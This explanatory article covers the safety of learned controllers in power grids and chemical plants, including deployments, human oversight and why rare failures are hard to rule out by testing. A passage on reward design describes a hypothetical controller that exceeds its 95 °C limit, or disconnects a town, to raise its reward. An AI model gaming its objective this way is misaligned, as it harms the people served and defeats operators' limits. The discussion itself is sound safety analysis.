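# The safety of AI systems that control power grids and factories, and whether many controllers are safer than one

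## What does it mean for an AI system to control a power grid or a factory?

Power grids, refineries and factories run largely under automatic control. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature or voltage, and a computer compares each reading with a target and adjusts a valve, switch or motor to bring the two closer. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology to distinguish it from office computing. An error in it can overheat a reactor or leave a city without power, whereas an error in an office program usually wastes time or money. For decades, operational technology has followed rules written by engineers, but some operators have begun to use machine-learned systems for parts of the job. These systems learn their rules from data or from practice in a simulator.

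One proposal for limiting the danger is to split the work among many controllers, so that no single one can bring down the whole grid or factory. "Many controllers" can mean several quite different designs, and whether the proposal helps depends a good deal on which one is used.

### The levels of operational technology

For example, a chemical reactor might be a steel tank in which a reaction gives off heat and the contents must stay near 80 °C. A thermometer sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with 80 °C and slightly opens or closes a valve on the cooling-water pipe. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control loop as a sensor (here, the thermometer), a controller with a target value called the set point (80 °C), and an actuator that changes the process (the valve).

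Engineers sort the equipment around such a loop into levels, using the Purdue model. The thermometer and the valve are field devices, at level 0. The controller, at level 1, is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats one short program many times a second. Level 2 is for local supervision, where an operator watches the reactor on a screen and a supervisory computer may lower the set point from 80 to 78 because the next stage of the plant is running warm. Level 3 covers the whole site, including its archives of past readings and its production and maintenance schedules. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where people decide how much of the product to make this month. The loops are nested, so the output of a slower loop becomes the set point of a faster one. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

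*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, groups uses of AI by these levels. At level 1, some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models, for instance to pick out abnormal readings. At levels 2 and 3, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and suggest actions to operators. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant.

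Much of the AI in power grids and factories advises the people who run them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations and leaves the decisions to people. PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory, envisions machine learning as a trusted partner for utility staff. CISA advises caution with systems that operate equipment directly, such as by moving a valve, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

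### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. *Balancing and Frequency Control*, a primer from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, compares this to a water utility keeping the level in a tank almost constant while pumps fill it and customers draw from it. The grid's frequency corresponds to the water level. All the conventional generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants deliver, and the frequency rises when the plants deliver too much.

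When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall from its normal 60 hertz. In the first seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall by giving up some of its energy, an effect called inertia. Governors, which are local controllers on each generator, then respond to the lower frequency by letting in more steam or water, without outside instruction. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control, a central program that typically collects readings every two to six seconds, does this by correcting the plants' output over one to ten minutes. Dispatch, the choice of which plants run and at what output, takes minutes to hours and rebuilds the reserves. If the frequency drops too far in the meantime, under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest.

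The frequency of a larger grid falls much less when it loses generation. According to NERC, losing 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, lowers the frequency by about 0.048 Hz in eastern North America and by 0.148 Hz in Texas, which has its own, much smaller grid.

Voltage varies from place to place, while frequency settles at the same value across a whole grid. The equipment that corrects voltage (generators, adjustable transformers, banks of capacitors) therefore has to be fairly close to the problem. Local voltage problems can still spread. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. An expert panel counted gaps in voltage control among the causes, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*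 (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, says a shortage of inertia was not to blame.

Protective relays act faster than almost anything else on the grid. A relay measures the current or voltage on one line or machine and opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves its permitted range, often within tens of milliseconds. It acts automatically because no control room could respond in time. The relay protects equipment by disconnecting it, and when it disconnects a line, the power that line carried shifts immediately to neighbouring lines. Operators therefore run the grid with enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one large component, a rule called N-1.

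*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, describes how control rooms work within such limits. Engineers look for lines that are overloaded or would be after one outage. They then use a simulator to test remedies such as switching the connections in a substation or changing which plants run. Each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a plant needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose.

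### Ordinary control and safety systems

Suppose the reactor's cooling valve sticks and the temperature climbs past 80 degrees. At 90, an alarm sounds and an operator has a chance to act. If the temperature reaches 100, a separate automatic system shuts off the feed of chemicals. If that fails too, a mechanical device such as a relief valve lets the pressure out. The temperatures are invented, but the order of these safeguards comes from *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a set of slides by Honeywell, which makes plant controls.

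A safety instrumented system performs the shutdown at 100 degrees. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines this as a designated set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. It is usually separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in the controller cannot also disable the shutdown, although NIST notes that some modern products combine the two. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, asks designers to look for hidden links between the control and safety systems, including shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff.

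A safety function needs one specification for what it must do and another for how reliably it must do it. In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. The commission's standard IEC 61508 grades the required reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the blade's interlock must meet SIL 2.

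The grades limit dangerous failures, meaning those that can leave the function unable to do its job. An unnecessary shutdown counts as a safe failure. The first and last columns of figures below give the bands that Rausand lists, and the middle column converts the hourly rates into years.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (function in frequent or constant use) | Average time between dangerous failures | Chance of failing when needed (function in rare use) |
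|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Ordinary control systems get little credit for reliability in this scheme. For a control system outside the safety category, HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. An owner who claims a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable must treat the controller as a safety-related system and engineer it as one. Human operators get even less credit. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred where the design and training are exceptionally good. A learned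 controller can therefore run a reactor from day to day without proof that it is extremely reliable, as long as something else keeps the risk low. If the controller performs a safety function itself, the standards require far more.

All this suits a reactor, which can be switched off. Rausand points out, however, that some equipment is safe only while control continues, and a grid comes close to that. Disconnecting a generator makes that generator safe, but the other plants must then supply the missing power, and if enough of them disconnect too, the grid blacks out.

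### What a learned controller is

The controller in the reactor loop most likely runs a formula that is about a century old, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If *e* is the gap between the measured temperature and the set point, the change in the valve's opening from its normal position is

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*_d d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants *K* and, for a simple process, can work out their effects on paper.

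A learned controller replaces the formula with a function fitted to data or simulation. The function is often a neural network with thousands of internal numbers or more, which no engineer chose individually. It can use dozens of measurements at once and allow for interactions between them that a single PID loop ignores. Engineers can train the controller to imitate the recorded decisions of skilled operators, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

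For the reactor, reinforcement learning would go roughly like this. Engineers build a simulator. At each step the controller receives the simulated temperatures, flows and pressures and puts out an action, say a valve position. The simulator calculates what the reactor would do over the next ten seconds and returns a reward, a number that the designers have defined: high when the temperature is near 80 and water use is low, with a heavy penalty above 95. Training then adjusts the controller's rule for choosing actions, its policy π, so as to raise the expected total reward

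*J*(π) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Early in training the valve movements are close to random, and it may take millions of steps before they become useful. No plant owner would allow that on a live reactor, hence the simulator. CISA likewise tells owners to validate and refine AI models in simulation before they deploy them. The finished policy depends heavily on how well the simulator matches the plant and on whether the reward captures what the designers wanted.

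Mussi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning works poorly on large power grids, where the number of possible actions grows with the size of the system. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed allow more than a million combinations. Giving each part of the grid its own learned controller can reduce this problem, whether or not it also makes the grid safer.

### One controller or many

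A hypothetical island grid runs at 60 Hz and has a 20-megawatt gas plant, a 10-megawatt battery and a small wind farm. The gas plant and the battery both have output to spare. The wind farm fails, and the grid loses 3 megawatts of supply.

Under central control, one computer receives every measurement on the island and issues every command. It detects the loss, finds the cheapest replacement, which might be 3 megawatts from the gas plant alone, and sends the order. The response depends entirely on that computer and the communication lines to it.

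Under decentralised control, the gas plant and the battery each have a controller that measures the local frequency and communicates with nothing else. Both follow a droop rule, as governors do. With the typical 5% setting, a frequency drop of 5%, or 3 Hz, would raise a unit's output by its full capacity. The two units have a combined capacity of 30 megawatts, so together they add 10 megawatts for each hertz the frequency falls. Ignoring the small drop in demand at lower frequency, the grid settles at 59.7 Hz. The gas plant supplies 2 extra megawatts and the battery 1, but the frequency does not return to 60 Hz.

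Distributed control adds messages between some of the controllers. Suppose the wind farm is linked to the battery and the battery is linked to the gas plant. News of the failure passes along these links. The battery and the gas plant can then raise their output in agreed shares until the frequency is back at 60 hertz, without any machine on the island having information about the whole grid.

Layered control keeps the two droop controllers and puts a central computer above them. The droop rule stops the frequency's fall at 59.7 hertz within seconds. Over the next few minutes, the central computer raises the two set points by a total of 3 megawatts, split in the cheapest way, and the frequency returns to 60. If the central computer fails, the local controllers keep running on their last set points. Large grids work this way, with automatic generation control above the governors. Most big plants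 also use layered control, although industry sells it as a "distributed control system". NIST describes such a system as having a central supervisory loop over a group of local controllers.

Controllers also differ in whether they can cover for one another. Redundant controllers can do the same job. The island might keep a second central computer on standby, much as the control network in one of NIST's examples has a backup control centre, and lose nothing when the first one breaks. Partitioned controllers each run a separate zone. If one controller runs the north of the island and another runs the south, a failure in the north leaves the north without a controller, while the south still has power. NIST credits modular plant design with reducing the effect of a single fault, but it doesn't make such losses less frequent.

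Controllers can be redundant for one task and partitioned for another. Suppose the gas plant's controller has frozen when the wind farm fails. The battery alone adds only 3.3 megawatts per hertz, so the frequency falls to 59.1 Hz, low enough that under-frequency relays on many American grids would already be disconnecting customers. The battery has partly covered for the gas plant in holding up the frequency, but it cannot run the plant's burners.

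### Safety, reliability and resilience

The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health, including harm that comes indirectly through damage to property or the environment. Reliability is the ability to do a required job for a stated time without failing. A reactor that shuts itself down every week for no good reason is unreliable, but it may be safe. Resilience is how much of a service survives a failure and how soon the rest returns. In the Iberian blackout, for example, it took around 17 hours to restore supply to the last customers. People who call many controllers "safer" than one may mean any of the three.

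The three can also conflict. Every generator, battery and solar inverter has a ride-through setting, which determines which disturbances it stays connected through. A cautious setting protects the device, but if thousands of devices on a grid share that setting, one disturbance can disconnect them all at once, when the grid most needs their power.

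## How much authority do learned controllers have today, and can people supervise them?

Most learned systems in power grids and factories still only forecast or advise. A few move valves, run cooling equipment or switch power lines, and their owners have published far more about savings than about safety.

For the reactor described earlier, a system with the least authority would forecast the temperature ten minutes ahead. With a little more authority, it would advise the operator to lower the set point from 80 to 78. The owner could also let it move the cooling valve itself, within limits that engineers have fixed. With the most authority, it would choose and carry out larger changes, such as stopping a pump, without approval. The boundaries are not sharp, since a controller that works within limits also moves the valve without approval for each movement. The important differences are how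 tightly the limits confine a controller and who can stop it.

### Forecasts and advice

Forecasting systems don't operate equipment, and anyone can overrule them by ignoring the forecast. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use. But if a forecast underestimates tomorrow's demand, it can still do harm, because the grid operator may start too few power plants. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for it. Its concerns included misconfiguration, cyberattacks and the brittleness of AI systems.

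Transmission operators have only begun to use AI for advice. One operator has a control-room tool called GridOptions that suggests several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the staff choose among them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first such tools in any control room and describes their use as "still in its infancy".

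Operators of local distribution networks use AI advice too. On 30 July 2025, hours after a typhoon reached the Chinese province of Zhejiang, a dispatcher in the city of Jiaxing used Qihang, an AI "virtual chief dispatcher", to help deal with a network fault. China Daily reports that in a pilot nearby, Qihang cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30% and made them over 40% more efficient at critical operations. Neither figure measures whether they made fewer mistakes.

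Language models have mostly been used as advisers in this work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, describes a move from models that forecast or optimise to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. An operator might ask which lines would overload if a certain transformer failed. The agent looks up the grid data, sets up the calculation, runs it in conventional software and puts the result into words. The arithmetic is as reliable as that software, but the agent can still pick the wrong transformer or misreport the answer.

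Much of the work on such agents in 2026 does not let them operate equipment. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents an assistant for transmission control rooms as decision support. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that drafts a plan for a distribution network, including a risk assessment, in ten minutes. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that gives the agent a module for taking action, as well as modules for perception, planning, memory and reflection. A Chinese grid company helped to fund the framework.

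### Controllers that move equipment

From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators put them into effect. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort. So by 2018 Google had let the system control cooling directly in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the data centre.

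Google's operators wrote the safety constraints for this system, and the local control system checked each command against its own limits. The AI system discarded any action whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. Staff could switch it off at any time and return to ordinary automatic control. Google also restricted the AI system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12% better than before at launch and around 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not report how often any of them was triggered.

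In early 2022 the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Ordinary automatic control had not compensated for the effects of the weather, so operators had been setting two valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

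Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies gave the controller direct control in stages. They trained it on a simulator, then checked it against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they ran it on live readings while veteran operators judged its instructions. For a time the operators entered its valve positions into the plant's control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The controller moved the valves itself only after these steps. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, and the staff could stop the AI and return to normal control.

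During the 35 days, one member of staff received several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and that nobody observed any problems. The company also called it robust, because the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa later wrote that a new version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If this was the same shutdown, the episode is weaker evidence that a learned controller can cope with a changed plant.

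Yokogawa has since used the same learning algorithm for a more ambitious job at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out of the solution so that the plant can reuse it. Too little amine or steam can leave poisonous, corrosive gas in the product, and too much wastes energy.

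Engineers trained the Fadhili agents on a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before deployment. They then connected the agents to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. They introduced the agents in three phases, starting with particular sections and ending with the core of the process. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. It also ran more steadily, and operators intervened by hand much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

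Yokogawa's announcement has no figures on safety, such as how often the agents reached a limit or how often an operator or a protective system had to take over. It also does not give the number of agents or explain how they coordinate. Fadhili therefore shows that several learned controllers can run a hazardous process together, but not that they are safer than one.

In Xinchang County, in eastern China, a learned system appears to have more freedom. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged in hot weather and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. A dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning stopped hydropower units and changed the operation of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes the response as instant and automatic. It mentions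 no approval by a dispatcher, no limits on what the agent may switch and no way to overrule it.

The published results from Xinchang are again about performance. Solar forecasts there are 97.2% accurate, and the local rate of renewable energy use has risen by about 32% in a year. The grid company plans to extend the system within the province. If a switching mistake overloaded another line, a protective relay might disconnect that line and leave customers without power, which would be worse than wasting some hydropower.

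### Is there time for a person to approve?

Solar output usually rises over minutes or hours, so a dispatcher in Xinchang might well have had time to approve the agent's plan. The operator with the overloaded line in the earlier example had five minutes to choose a remedy, which is enough time to read a recommendation and test it in a simulator if the operator already knows the state of the grid.

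Approval becomes impractical as decisions come faster. A system that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Automatic generation control takes readings every two to six seconds, so a person who had to approve each correction would face 4,800 to 14,400 requests per shift. Protective relays act too fast for a person to approve each action, so people choose and test the settings in advance and review the results afterwards.

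NERC said in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the human operator should have the final input. This fits CISA's caution about AI that operates equipment directly, and the rule is workable for dispatch and most planned switching. But it would rule out automation that grids have relied on for decades if it were applied literally to the fastest controls.

The case for letting AI act without approval is that waiting for a person can be dangerous. ERCOT stresses that operators have to respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, though it uses this point to argue for faster advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is best known for its doubts about automation, but Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,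 she added, they should not build the process.

However, this is an argument for automation in general. Relays and governors already use simple rules to act within milliseconds or seconds, so speed alone doesn't justify replacing them with a learned controller. A learned controller would have to reliably make better decisions in the same time.

### What automation does to the operator

Where an AI system acts alone, its owner usually counts on a person to take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes taking over harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must handle the hardest situations without the practice the easy ones used to provide.

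Suppose a learned controller has run the reactor's cooling valve for three years and then fails, so a veteran operator has to take over. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so after three years of watching, the veteran may handle the valve like a beginner. Something is probably wrong with the reactor already, or no one would need to take over. The veteran may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are making the temperature swing.

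Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get that time. Five minutes may be far too short for an operator who has not been following the grid to deal with an overloaded line.

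Constant watching would keep the operator informed, but people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited 1950 research by Mackworth, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken.

A good controller can also hide a fault. If the reactor's cooling pump slowly wears out, the controller opens the valve a little further each day and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual control movements like these and to fail obviously.

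Asking operators to check a computer's decisions can make a system perform worse. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which this happened when operators had a computer to help them. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She also called the checking "an impossible task", because owners install a computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, then expect a person to judge whether it has decided well.

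Her advice was that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them using methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Learned controllers tend not to work this way. Staff at the ENEOS plant value theirs partly because it makes valve movements that no human would think of and can work two valves at once. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but this did not prevent the nervous phone calls.

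Learned controllers may also improve operators' skills. The ENEOS staff said they could pick up new know-how by watching the controller, and Google's operators learned from their system to spread the cooling load over more equipment. Yokogawa also says that ending manual valve work improves safety by preventing human error and reducing stress. Bainbridge would have doubted that people retain what they learn by watching, since she thought such knowledge develops only through use. Operators may now make fewer errors in normal running but also be less able to take over. Neither ENEOS nor Aramco has published a test of how well its operators can still run the process by hand.

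Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Operators of the most successful automatic systems might need the most training, since they get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, found that the same ironies persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable, but published cases cannot show how common they are.

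Designers can also make the person's decision easier by removing bad options. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw drones that had run into trouble and chose what to do next. A simulated AI system either left all six actions open or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The system was always right, so fewer options meant a safer result. If only one of the six actions is correct, a person who guesses will pick it one time in six with all six open, half the time with two, and every time with one.

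By then the overseer contributes only a click, and the researchers wanted to know how such restrictions affect people's sense of moral responsibility. A real system will sometimes be wrong, and if it greys out the correct action, even a skilled overseer cannot choose it.

### One operator and hundreds of controllers

Dividing a grid or a factory among many controllers gives the operator more to supervise. Suppose one control desk, staffed around the clock, looks after 300 learned controllers, and each needs a ten-minute human decision about once a week. That is 50 hours of work in a 168-hour week, so the desk is busy less than a third of the time. Then a storm hits, and 30 controllers need a decision at once. If every decision is due within 20 minutes, the operator can make only two of the 30. Even with unlimited time, about three of the 30 decisions would be wrong if the operator failed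 one time in ten, as HSE typically assumes. The figures are invented, but storms and faults on real grids do affect many devices together.

Air-traffic control offers one model for dividing supervision among people. In an example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), front-line staff each watch their own sector closely and can override or ignore the AI's recommendations there. Supervisors follow several sectors in less detail, monitor staff workload, and can reassign work or disable a faulty system. A grid operator could copy this arrangement, but paying enough front-line staff would use up some of the savings from automation. A supervisor who sees only totals could also miss one AI controller that is behaving badly while the other 299 look normal.

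The operator could instead let the controllers settle more cases by themselves at busy times. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes this for computer-security teams and names industrial control as another possible use. It also acknowledges that operators may learn to approve whatever the system does, and that people become more complacent when they have several tasks at once. The proposal depends on the untested hypothesis that measurements of the working environment can predict when people will get worse at reviewing.

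As a safeguard, the system would record every case it handled without the operator, and people would have to review a sample. Reviewers who checked a random 5% would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding a mistake that happened once. If the same mistake happened 20 times, their chance of finding it at least once would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sampling is much better at finding repeated errors than single ones, but it finds either kind only after the equipment has moved.

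Such a review also requires good records, which many utilities may not have. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities would be unable to trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done with that information and why.

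## Why is it hard to show that a learned controller is safe?

An owner who lets a learned controller act without a person's approval needs good reason to believe that it will very rarely do something dangerous. A learned controller has no short formula that an engineer could use to work this out, so the owner has to rely mainly on testing. But tests miss some kinds of failure, and showing that a failure is rare takes an enormous amount of testing.

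### How a learned controller goes wrong

A learned controller may do well in conditions that resemble its training and badly in others. Suppose the reactor's simulator never included a cooling pump running at half speed. When the real pump slows to that speed, the neural network still outputs a valve position, because it does so for any set of readings, but it was never trained to choose a good one in that condition. Recorded data have similar gaps. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (2021) that some important tasks in grid control rooms are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career. A controller that learned by imitating those operators might have no example to copy.

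The simulator can also behave differently from the real equipment. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple simulator with a detailed one on a common fault, in which protection briefly disconnects one of a line's three phases and then reconnects it. The comparison uses a model of the western North American grid with 240 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The detailed simulator takes about half a minute of computing for each second of grid time, while the simple one finishes a whole run in about 0.19 seconds.

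One second after the line was back in service, the simple simulator's frequencies and phase angles had a relative error of 0.24 to 0.4. Tuning two of its settings to match the detailed simulator cut the average error to about 0.1. The mismatch also kept growing after the line was restored. The study didn't involve a learned controller, but a controller that needs millions of practice steps would probably train on the simple simulator because it is faster, so it would learn on a grid that swings differently from the real one.

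Even with a perfect simulator, the reward may encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose that running the reactor hotter earns the controller 2 extra points per step, because it gains more points for saving water than it loses for straying from 80 °C. Running hotter also takes the temperature past 95 °C once in 1,000 steps, at a penalty of 1,000 points. Over 1,000 steps the controller gains 2,000 points and loses 1,000, so training pushes it towards running hot. The designers meant 95 °C as a limit, but the controller can still increase its total reward by exceeding it. Similarly, a grid controller rewarded only for keeping lines below their limits could learn to disconnect a town, because that reduces the load on the lines.

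Equipment also changes after training. As scale builds up inside the reactor's cooling pipes, the same valve opening removes less heat. A PID loop's integral term would correct for this, but a learned controller without a similar correction might let the temperature settle a few degrees too high. Mussi and colleagues name ageing equipment and growing demand as sources of such change on power grids. CISA warns that models drift when their input data differs from their training data, for instance after a change to a production process, but its list of risks doesn't include how fast this happens.

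Finally, a controller can receive false readings. If the reactor's thermometer sticks at 80 while the contents warm up, a PID loop will leave the valve where it is. A learned controller that uses dozens of readings might do better, because the other readings conflict with the thermometer's, or worse, because it was never trained on such a combination. On a grid, a false report that a switch is closed could lead a controller to send power towards a line already near its limit.

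Developers don't always know which inputs their software depends on. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Such a dependency is probably even harder to find in a neural network, which has no readable instructions to search.

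### What can an owner conclude from a test without failures?

If a controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before, its chance of getting through a test of *T* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λ*T*). If we divide the test into *n* short intervals, the chance of getting through each one without such a failure is about 1 − λ*T*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*T*) as the intervals become shorter.

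If the test ends without a failure, the owner can reject any rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. By the usual convention, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound. A controller with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*T*.

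Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, as SIL 3 requires, therefore takes 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. Ladkin lists the hours needed for each safety integrity level, but notes that IEC 61508 sets these rates for whole safety functions, not software alone. The last two columns convert his figures into calendar time.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | With one controller | With 1,000 controllers |
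|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

By this calculation, a year without failure rules out only rates above three failures a year. The ENEOS plant had slightly less than a year without failure when it adopted its controller.

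A function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, is much easier to test than a controller that runs all day, which has no separate demands to count. To show that an emergency shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need 3,000 successful demands, which they can create on a test rig.

Two papers from 1993 made the general argument. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would need 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still need 114 years.

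Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could do better by fixing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. They applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

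Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

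They also calculated that, for somebody with no other knowledge, a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a chance of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. After one good year, the chance of a second is therefore one half, and the chance of ten more good years is 1 in 11. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

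### Why a thousand controllers may not give a thousand times the evidence

Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system to be tested at once. Battery and solar controllers are much cheaper, and a large grid may have thousands. A thousand identical ones would run for a combined 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but those hours count in full as test hours only if the controllers' operating experiences are independent of one another and representative of future use.

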